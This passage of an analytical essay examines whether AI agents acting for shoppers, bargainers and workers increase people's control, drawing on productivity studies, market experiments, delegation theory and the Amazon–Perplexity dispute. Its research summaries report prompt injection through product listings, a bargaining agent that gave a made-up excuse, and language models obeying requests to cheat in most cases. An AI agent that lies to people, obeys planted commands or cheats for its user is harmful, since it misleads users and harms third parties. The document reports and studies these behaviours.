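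Agents like this may also change the shop's behaviour. If the shop delivers 10,000 broken lamps a year and 5% of buyers pursue a claim, refunds cost it $18,000. If agents raise that share to 80%, refunds cost $288,000, and better packaging may be cheaper than paying them. If the shop then improves its packaging, customers who never complain would also receive fewer broken lamps.

### Bargaining over shared problems

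Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the argument from shopping to public disputes. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks diesel trucks for a fee to use the family's street, and each truck's agent either pays or takes another route. A neighbour in labour on her way to hospital passes free. In another, a factory plans to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents almost instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the increase.

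AI agents that bargain on people's behalf would give scattered people a power they rarely have, because organising 10,000 neighbours is normally a huge job. But easier bargaining doesn't settle who has to pay whom. Suppose a factory near 10,000 residents would gain $2 million from extra emissions. Each resident would want $500 to put up with the emissions but could afford only $50 to prevent them. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them $5 million, so it doesn't pollute. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can raise only $500,000, so it does. The outcome depends on who holds the legal right, even though the residents' preferences and agents are the same in both cases.

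Krier accepts that the rights people start with affect the outcome, and that a poor farmer may sell his rights cheaply because he needs cash. He would let existing law and democratic politics decide the starting rights, and suggests vouchers so that everyone can afford an agent. Much of the residents' control over their air therefore still depends on politics.

People also have reasons to bluff, even when their agents bargain quickly. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, Krier would have each homeowner privately enter the lowest payment she would accept. Software would turn these figures into one offer, with the same price for everyone. He argues that exaggerating would only risk losing the deal. But if every homeowner must agree, the price must be at least the highest figure entered, so whoever enters that figure can raise the price by exaggerating. To deter absurd demands,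 Krier would tax the value each owner claims, which might work but requires an authority that can impose the tax. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure, however fast, can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

### How much time and output people gain

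Experiments support the first premise for many separate tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) summarises two studies. In one, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that assessors rated 18% better. In the other, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers, who resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI help. Less experienced workers improved most, while the most skilled worked slightly faster, sometimes with slightly lower quality.

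In both studies, AI assisted people who still did the job. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. The engineers already had AI help in their code editors, so the estimate covers only what the agents added beyond that help. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so the result depends on how well the researchers estimated what adopters would have done without them. The researchers also warn that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

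A better model may add much less to productivity than having an agent at all. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who lost access with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

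The title claims more than the data can show. Developers were already merging more than nine in ten requests, so that share had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 requests, developers merging their own requests accounted for 95% of merges, so a merge is weak evidence that anyone else valued the work. In a separate comparison across six model upgrades, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more requests a week, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful gain remains possible.

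Faster service can also leave customers less satisfied. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. Some of the workers dealt with non-standard enquiries themselves and supervised an AI agent that handled the standard ones. The standard chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Chats that the agent finished without human help were 64.6% shorter and rated 0.858 points lower.

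Customers in these chats that the agent handled alone were no more likely than others to come back with the same problem, so the agent seems to have solved about as many problems as a person would. A customer who only wanted a refund saved time and lost nothing, but one who also wanted a sympathetic hearing was worse off. Ratings for the chats that people still handled rose by 0.091 points, probably because the workers could give them more attention. The agent dates from 2024, and newer ones may be more pleasant to talk to.

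### Who received the gain

Someone who saves an hour at work doesn't necessarily get to keep it. Her employer can pay her more, send her home early, give her more work or employ fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Fortune (2025) reports the study's estimate that 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. The rest may have gone to employers, to customers through lower prices, or to workers as an easier day.

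*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) again found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. By then, most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and had responded mainly by reorganising tasks.

In South Korea, workers seem to have kept much of the time that AI saved them. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea. Those who had used AI in the past week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8%. The time they saved had almost no correlation with changes in their output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day.

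That leisure gave the workers more control because they decided how to spend the time, but an employer who notices can take it away by raising their targets. Similarly, Alibaba paid its workers for each standard chat whether they or the agent handled it, so they could earn the same with less effort, but only while the company kept that rule.

### The pace of organisational change

Individual gains can also disappear inside an organisation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that by the time of a large 2024 industry survey, most people expected AI to make individual developers more productive, yet their organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably.

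Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had described AI as a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, but they also counted electricity and the internet as normal.

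Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take bottlenecks seriously. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's harshest critics expect the same, so they focus on slowing AI down. Other people recognize the bottlenecks but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. If AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they would look for ways to speed up testing, such as simulating part of it on computers.

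The Danish results fit this view, since chatbots spread quickly while pay and hours hardly changed. Hua's null result supports the view less than it seems to, because developers weren't waiting for anyone's approval. The typical pull request was merged within half an hour, usually by its own author.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people will have more time to notice and correct mistakes than forecasts based on AI capabilities suggest. Scores on tests such as the Remote Labor Index can rise steeply within a year, but a hospital can't rewrite its procedures that fast. A slow change can still be harmful, and the gradual disempowerment hypothesis describes such a change.

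Bottlenecks are also often where people exercise control. Clinical trials delay good drugs, but they let regulators reject bad ones. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions rather than bypass them, but it will be hard to tell which delays are wasteful and which give people a chance to refuse.

### Whether buyers influence what companies make

More output gives people more to choose from, but not necessarily more say in what companies make. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could also give them more say. An agent that ignores flattery and misleading adverts would spend its user's money on better products, so producers would have more reason to invest in what people want than in what they can be persuaded to buy. If this happened widely, consumers would have more influence over the economy than they do now, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear they will have less.

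How much control people gain would depend heavily on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring themselves from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a shopping platform lends to its visitors. The borrowed agent may work better on that platform because it has the platform's data, but it may steer people towards whatever earns the platform most. Rothschild and colleagues describe a similar choice between an open web, where any agent can deal with any other, and "walled gardens" that a few companies control. In March 2025 Meta began offering businesses free agents that only users of its platforms could reach.

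Sellers may also take most of the gain. Suppose a camera costs a shop $300, Ana would pay up to $500 for it, and Ben would pay up to $350. At a single price of $400, only Ana buys, and she and the shop each gain $100. If the buyers' agents reveal what they would pay, the shop can charge Ana $490 and Ben $340. Both now buy, so the market is more efficient, but the buyers together gain only $20 and the shop gains $230. Ana would do better with an agent that kept her limit secret.

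A buyer's influence depends on her share of all spending, even when prices fall for everyone. If she and everybody else can afford twice as much, companies have no more reason than before to serve her rather than somebody richer.

### When everyone has an agent

An agent that writes applications helps the first job seeker who uses it. Suppose 100 people want ten jobs, each at a different employer, and each person has time for one application. Employers then receive ten applications on average. If everyone uses an agent to apply for every job, each employer receives 100, but there are still only ten jobs. The matches may be better, because people are considered for jobs they would have missed. However, Shahidi and colleagues warn that having so many applications can make it harder for employers to pick the right candidate.

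Effort also used to carry information. An applicant who spent an evening on a letter probably wanted the job, as a reader of Krier's essay commented, but a letter that takes no effort doesn't show this. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to reintroduce a barrier, such as a charge for each post. A fee would reduce the number of posts, but it would be hardest on people with little money. Giving everyone an equal ration avoids that problem. For example, the American Economic Association lets each candidate on its job market send two signals of special interest to employers, and candidates can't buy more.

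The same thing could happen to the $60 claim. The shop might get its own agent, which immediately answers every letter with a request for another document. If this cuts the buyer's chance of success to 15%, her expected refund is $9 and the claim is barely worth the $5 it costs. If the shop then requires her to phone them herself and she spends an hour on hold, the cost rises to about $30 and she gives up again. The gain from her agent therefore depends on rules about how companies must handle complaints, such as deadlines and limits on what they may demand.

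Public decisions are also vulnerable to fake participation, and were before agents existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Agents make it easier to write a thoughtful comment, but also to write a million of them in the names of people who don't exist. If officials can't tell real comments from fake ones, they may stop reading them, which would leave a citizen with a real objection less influence than she had when comments were harder to write.

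### Goals that don't become cheaper

Some things people want are scarce because other people want them too. The economist Fred Hirsch called these "positional" goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). If every student had an excellent AI tutor, they would all learn more, but a university with 2,000 places could still admit only 2,000 of them, and only a tenth of the students could finish in the top tenth. The tutor would give more control to a student who wants to know chemistry, but not to one who wants to be the best chemist in her year, because her rivals would have tutors too.

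Agents can't increase everyone's share in collective decisions either. In a town of 100,000 voters, each person has one vote in 100,000, however good their agents are. An agent can still explain a planning proposal and find neighbours who agree, which may help people who now take no part in politics. Krier would settle commercial matters by price and community values by equal votes. Somebody has to decide which matters belong in which group, and that decision may matter more than how many agents anyone has. A rich developer who has only one vote on a new road might outbid the residents if the road were treated as a commercial matter.

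Easier bargaining also helps least when one party is the government. A court can make a delivery company pay the fee it promised, but nobody can reliably force a government to keep a bargain with its citizens, because it controls the courts and the police. Krier acknowledges this problem, which economists call the political Coase theorem, and hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage governments from breaking promises. That might work where voters can remove the government. Where they can't, officials can ignore a request even if an agent has found out exactly what its user wants and expressed it perfectly.

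## Delegation: when handing over a task keeps control

An agent that pursues a refund or haggles with landlords for someone gives her more control only if it does what she wants. Economists call the difficulty of ensuring this the principal-agent problem. It arises when an agent knows more about the work than the principal, the person it acts for, and also wants something different. Either condition alone is fairly harmless. A homeowner who could see everything her builder did could refuse to pay for bad wiring, even if he wanted to cut corners. And if he cared about the house as much as she does, it wouldn't matter that she can't judge wiring.

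### Four conditions for keeping control

A principal who hands over a task keeps control if the result still depends on what she wants. Her wishes have to reach the agent, and the agent has to act on them. No agent manages this every time, so she also needs a way to find and correct failures. That gives four conditions:

1. The agent understands her instruction, including the parts she took for granted.
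2. The agent is loyal, meaning that it puts her interests ahead of anyone else's.
3. She can notice bad results.
4. She can dismiss the agent, and then replace it or do the work herself.

Skill isn't on the list because a principal can handle incompetence the same way as disloyalty, by noticing the bad work and dismissing the agent.

She is protected from a failing agent only if she can both notice its failures and dismiss it. If she notices a fraction *d* of the failures and dismisses the agent the first time she notices one, she suffers 1/*d* failures on average. That is two if she notices half of them, and 50 if she notices one in 50. If she notices none, or can't dismiss the agent, the failures continue indefinitely.

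The prospect of dismissal can also keep an agent loyal in the first place. Suppose a broker can make a secret profit *g* on a trade, and would lose future business worth *W* if his client found out. Self-interest keeps him honest if

*dW* > *g*.

If the secret profit on a trade is $50 and the client's future business is worth $1,000, the threat of losing that business is a deterrent only if she can catch more than one such trade in 20. An AI agent has no career to protect, so this threat works only on the company that provides it. That company may run the same agent for millions of people, and if none of them can detect a small disadvantage, the company loses no business by allowing it.

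### Lawyers, brokers and civil servants

Defenders of delegation point out that people already depend on agents they can't fully check. A client signs a contract that only her lawyer fully understands, an investor lets a broker trade for him, and voters leave most of the work of government to civil servants they will never meet. Few people would say that hiring a lawyer means losing control of your affairs. If an AI agent has the same relationship to its user as a lawyer has to a client, using one shouldn't mean losing control either.

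Human agents set a lower standard than this argument may suggest. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared the homes that American estate agents sold for clients with the homes they sold for themselves. The agents' own homes stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer and sold for 3.7% more than comparable client homes. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only $150 from an extra $10,000, so he has little reason to advise a client to wait. Most clients never find out, and they still sell their homes. People can therefore keep fairly good control when they delegate, even if the agent isn't perfectly loyal.

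Institutions supply much of that control. A lawyer needs a licence, has legal duties of loyalty and confidentiality to the client, and generally can't represent both sides of the same dispute. Clients can usually dismiss their lawyer at any time and can sue for negligence. Ministers often can't dismiss civil servants so easily, but auditors and courts examine civil servants' work, and voters can remove ministers.

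AI agents meet some of the conditions at least as well as people do. They understand ordinary language, and a user can dismiss one without notice by cancelling a subscription, provided she can still do the work herself or find a replacement. But dismissal helps less if the replacement is another copy of the same model. AI agents meet the loyalty condition least well, because they have no professional licence that they could lose for disloyalty, and one company's model can act for both the buyer and the seller in the same deal.

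### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's own model, Claude, acted for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office to let AI agents trade their belongings. Each had a budget of $100, which the company later paid as a gift card, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, the prices they wanted and the style their agent should use. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system, without human intervention, and they couldn't ask the people they represented to approve a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way in the real world.

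The company ran four markets in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market was real, and all its agents ran on Opus. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees later met and exchanged the goods. Participants saw the results of all four markets and answered a survey before they learned which one was real or how the markets differed.

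The *p*-values below give the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
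| Satisfaction with a deal, on a seven-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item cost $12, so the buyer's saving was about a fifth of a typical price. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, because the completed deals were not randomly assigned.

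People whose agents got them worse deals hardly seemed to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Getting $38 for an old bike may seem fair to someone who doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the disadvantage was easy to miss, but it doesn't rule out that people could detect it.

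Telling an agent how to bargain made no measurable difference. Some participants asked for kindness to colleagues, while one wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less than others. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its user's request. Sellers seem to have had more influence through the prices they set than through the attitude they requested, and the model Anthropic assigned also mattered more than the attitude. Anthropic cites other research that found prompting strategies do affect results,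 so this may not hold elsewhere.

One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had inferred his taste very accurately from a short interview, but it had no information about what he owned, which he wouldn't have needed to state if he had been shopping for himself. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog, apologised for a slow reply and gave a made-up house move as the reason.

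The agents therefore understood most instructions but lacked some of the background. Their loyalty was hardly at risk, because no shop or advertiser was paying to influence them. Many people with weaker agents seem not to have noticed their disadvantage. Participants also couldn't dismiss an agent once trading began, although they had agreed to this and the stakes were low. 46% said they would pay for such a service, but all of them had volunteered and worked for the company that built the agents, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of the public's.

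### A simulated market

In a larger market, even a loyal agent may have trouble finding the best deal. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, most of them researchers at Microsoft, built a simulation in which agents for invented customers dealt with agents for invented restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music, and a deal was useful only if it included everything. The customer's gain was

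*U* = *VF* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of having the request met, *F* is 1 if the deal includes everything and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants a plate of tacos that usually costs $12, with live music, gains $14 if her agent finds both for $10. If the restaurant has no music, she loses the $10.

When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. With an ordinary search tool, the agents from the large AI companies did worse but still beat a buyer who picks the cheapest menu without asking about extras. These results are good evidence that agents can find out things a customer would never have time to ask about.

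When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this preference is related to the fall in customers' gains, because an agent that talks to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

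GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these tests, and all the models are now old, so current agents may choose better. But a customer would find this kind of failure hard to notice, because she receives the tacos and the music at a reasonable price and never sees the offer that came ten seconds later.

### Who else can steer an agent

A practical way to judge an AI agent's loyalty is to ask who besides its principal can change what it does. The developer trains the model and gives it standing instructions. A shop decides what appears on the page, in what order and with which labels. Advertisers pay for better positions. A restaurant can influence a customer's agent without bribing it, simply by replying quickly. In *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) place agents in a line of intermediaries that includes search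 engines and social media. They argue that agents differ from earlier intermediaries partly because they act for people as well as helping them find things.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a shop can influence an agent. They built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings for goods such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose something suitable for a typical person. For each product type, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Because the changes were random, differences in what the agents bought can't come from hidden differences in quality.

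The researchers then estimated a coefficient *β* for each feature. Adding a feature multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by *e*<sup>*β*</sup>. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" label had a coefficient of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its chance to about 24%. The table gives the new chance for a product that starts at 10%, after a single change.

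| Change to a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

With Gemini, a seller whose product gained the "Overall Pick" label could have charged 138% more without becoming less likely to make the sale. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top would have offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude and GPT-4.1, but only about a 17% increase with Gemini. The agents partly resisted advertising, since a "Sponsored" label made them less likely to choose a product. But advertisers usually pay for a better position too, which can easily outweigh the effect of the label.

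Sellers can also influence agents by rewording a listing. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the description of one product in each category, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of cases, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. A dishonest seller could go further and hide commands in a description, an attack called prompt injection. The commands that Bansal and colleagues wrote for their tests include a fake system instruction to always choose a particular restaurant.

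The developer has the most influence. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top and market shares shifted substantially. A user of this agent might not know that anything had happened, though they would probably ask a human buyer why his habits had changed overnight. A company could also deliberately change its model to favour its business partners, and the agent's explanation for each choice would look just as plausible to the user.

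Users can recover some of this influence by stating what they want. The newest models almost never failed when the instructions specified a budget, colour or brand. Telling the models to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it and weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" label, but they still favoured products at the top of the page when told to ignore position.

People also favour items at the top of the page and trust a shop's recommendations. The study had no human shoppers for comparison, so it doesn't establish that agents are easier to steer than people. It does show a difference in scale, because a single model applies the same habits for everyone who uses it, while human shoppers' habits vary. A seller who discovers what affects one model's choices can therefore influence all of those purchases at once.

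### Amazon and Perplexity

The most prominent legal dispute over shopping agents, between Amazon and Perplexity, is partly about who controls them. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent that can shop. When a user sends the agent to Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, passes them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the store. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in the label that browsers send to websites. That identification would have let Amazon block the agent.

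Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer hacking laws. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity's conduct trespass by code instead of by lockpick, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. The JOLT Digest explains that the court held Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's consent. An appeals court suspended the order and then, on 4 August, set it aside.

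The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Smith wrote that the agent is a tool, not a person, and that on these facts the user accesses Amazon with its help. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using a browser. The decision, which he stressed was narrow, didn't settle whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, or whether a company with more control over its agent would itself count as accessing the store.

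The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the ruling doesn't stop Amazon from restricting agents through its terms of service, which the company now relies on. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, an agent from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. According to a headline a few days later from TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. The courts therefore have to decide whether a shop can use its terms to exclude an agent that its customer has chosen.

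Amazon has some reasonable objections. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also argued in court that Perplexity's agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the appeals court found its evidence of harm weak. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Both companies' criticisms may be right. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

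The case affects an agent's loyalty to a customer and her ability to dismiss it in opposite ways. If Amazon can exclude outside agents, she can dismiss Amazon's own assistant only by shopping for herself or going elsewhere, and Amazon controls both how products are displayed and the agent that buys them. If outside agents can use the site freely, she can choose among them, but each takes instructions from its developer's servers that she never sees. Requiring agents to identify themselves would make it easier to hold them responsible, but also easier for shops to block them or show them different prices.

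### Signed spending mandates

Payment companies need to know whether a person approved what an agent is buying. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol as the work of more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses signed "mandates", which are digital records of what the user has authorised. The user's phone or computer signs each mandate with a secret key, so a shop or bank can check that the signature is the user's and that nobody has altered the record.

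In the system as Google announced it in September 2025, the type of mandate depends on whether the user is present. If she is, the agent finds the goods and she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to act while she is away, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It might allow the agent to buy running shoes in her size for up to $120 before Friday. The agent can complete the purchase only when an offer meets those terms. The bank also receives a record showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

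These records settle some important disputes. If the agent spends $150, the mandate proves that it exceeded its authority. If the user falsely denies ordering the shoes, the shop can produce her signature. Many human arrangements, such as a quick phone call to a broker, leave worse evidence. Mandates also limit the damage from a hijacked agent, because a thief who controls it still can't spend more than the user allowed.

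But a mandate doesn't show whether the user understood it or whether the agent served her well within its limits. There may be 200 pairs of shoes under $120. An agent would comply with the mandate whether it compared them all or chose a pair because it was in the top row, because the seller replied first or because the agent's developer earned a commission. The man with two identical snowboards could have signed a valid mandate for the second. An agent that overpays by 10% on purchases worth $2,000 a month costs the user $200 a month without breaking a rule. She can write narrower mandates, but then she does more of the choosing herself.

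Mandates also don't settle how sure an agent should be before it spends the money. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies an agent that can recommend a product, add it to the cart, check out and buy it. The agent has a standing instruction to complete the purchase and avoid bothering the user. A second, cheaper model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, not the instruction to buy. If it rates the information as insufficient, the agent can go no further than asking for confirmation. For example, if a shopper is allergic to wool and a jumper's listing doesn't mention the material, the agent can't buy it without asking the shopper first. This makes the agent less likely to buy on a guess, though the shopper still depends on whoever designed the second model.

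### Agents that obey too well

An agent that does exactly what its principal wants can still be bad for everyone else. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves.

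Participants were less honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine, especially when they could give it vague instructions. About 75% stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as which number to report for each die roll. Another group only set a general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them profit from a lie without asking for one. Only 12% to 16% of that group asked for full honesty.

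People in the study also wrote instructions in ordinary language, which were given to human agents and to language models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People didn't always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But when an instruction plainly called for cheating, human agents obeyed in roughly 25% to 40% of cases and the models in roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the task. Warnings in the models' instructions reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited cheating on the task in question, which requires someone to anticipate that kind of cheating. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often, so the exact rates are likely to become outdated sooner than the comparison between vague and explicit instructions.

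These findings complicate the comparison with lawyers and civil servants, who sometimes refuse improper instructions. A tax adviser who won't hide income reduces her client's control over his tax bill, but she protects other taxpayers and may save him from a decision he would regret. An AI agent that never refuses gives its principal more control over his own goals but leaves other people less protected from him. A signed mandate wouldn't necessarily reveal improper conduct. If a landlord authorises his agent to get the highest rent it can and the agent lies to the tenants about rival offers, the mandate will show only that he asked for the highest rent.

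## The argument that people cannot check what agents do

A landlord whose AI agent lies to his tenants could find out by reading its messages, but he would need staff to read them if it wrote thousands a day. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that once machine work is nearly free, people's time to check it will be the scarce resource, and that companies will use more and more unchecked work.

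### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The theory compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have an agent do the task. In the simplest version it is

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *i* / *K*<sub>C</sub>,

where *i* runs from 0 for the task that is easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest, and *K*<sub>C</sub> combines computing power with the knowledge that agents can draw on. Doubling *K*<sub>C</sub> halves the cost of every task. A firm automates a task when this cost is below *w*, the wage it would pay a person.

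The cost to verify is what a firm pays to have a person check the result:

*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* × *t*<sub>fb</sub>(*i*) / *S*<sub>nm</sub>.

Here *t*<sub>fb</sub> is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right, and *S*<sub>nm</sub> is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code doesn't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Experienced checkers can often judge the work sooner, but they charge more. If one checker works twice as fast as another and charges three times as much, each check costs 50% more. A firm pays for a check only if the cost is below *B*, its verification budget for the task.

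These comparisons sort tasks into four groups, with names from Catalini and colleagues.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Mathematical proofs belong in the safe zone, where people can check agents' work, because people can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how an AI found it. Corporate strategy may end up in the runaway zone, where agents can do the work but people can't readily check it, because an agent can write a persuasive plan in minutes and the plan's failure may not show for years.

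Adding up the tasks gives four quantities for the whole economy:

- agent measurability, *m*<sub>A</sub>, the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people
- human measurability, *m*<sub>H</sub>, the share that people can afford to check
- the measurability gap, Δ*m* = *m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>H</sub>
- the verifiable share, *s*<sub>v</sub>, the share that is both cheap to automate and affordable to check

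More computing power pushes *m*<sub>A</sub> towards 1 but does not directly raise *m*<sub>H</sub>, which rises only if checkers gain experience, results appear sooner or firms agree to pay more. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the gap between the two to widen, especially as automation removes the junior work in which people learn to check.

The gap can be misleading, however. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet half of the tasks agents can cheaply do are too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues accept this and say the danger lies in *m*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>v</sub>, which is 30% here.

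### The Hollow Economy

Unchecked work does harm only when it is also wrong. The theory measures that harm as

*X*<sub>A</sub> = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*<sub>v</sub>)*L*<sub>a</sub>,

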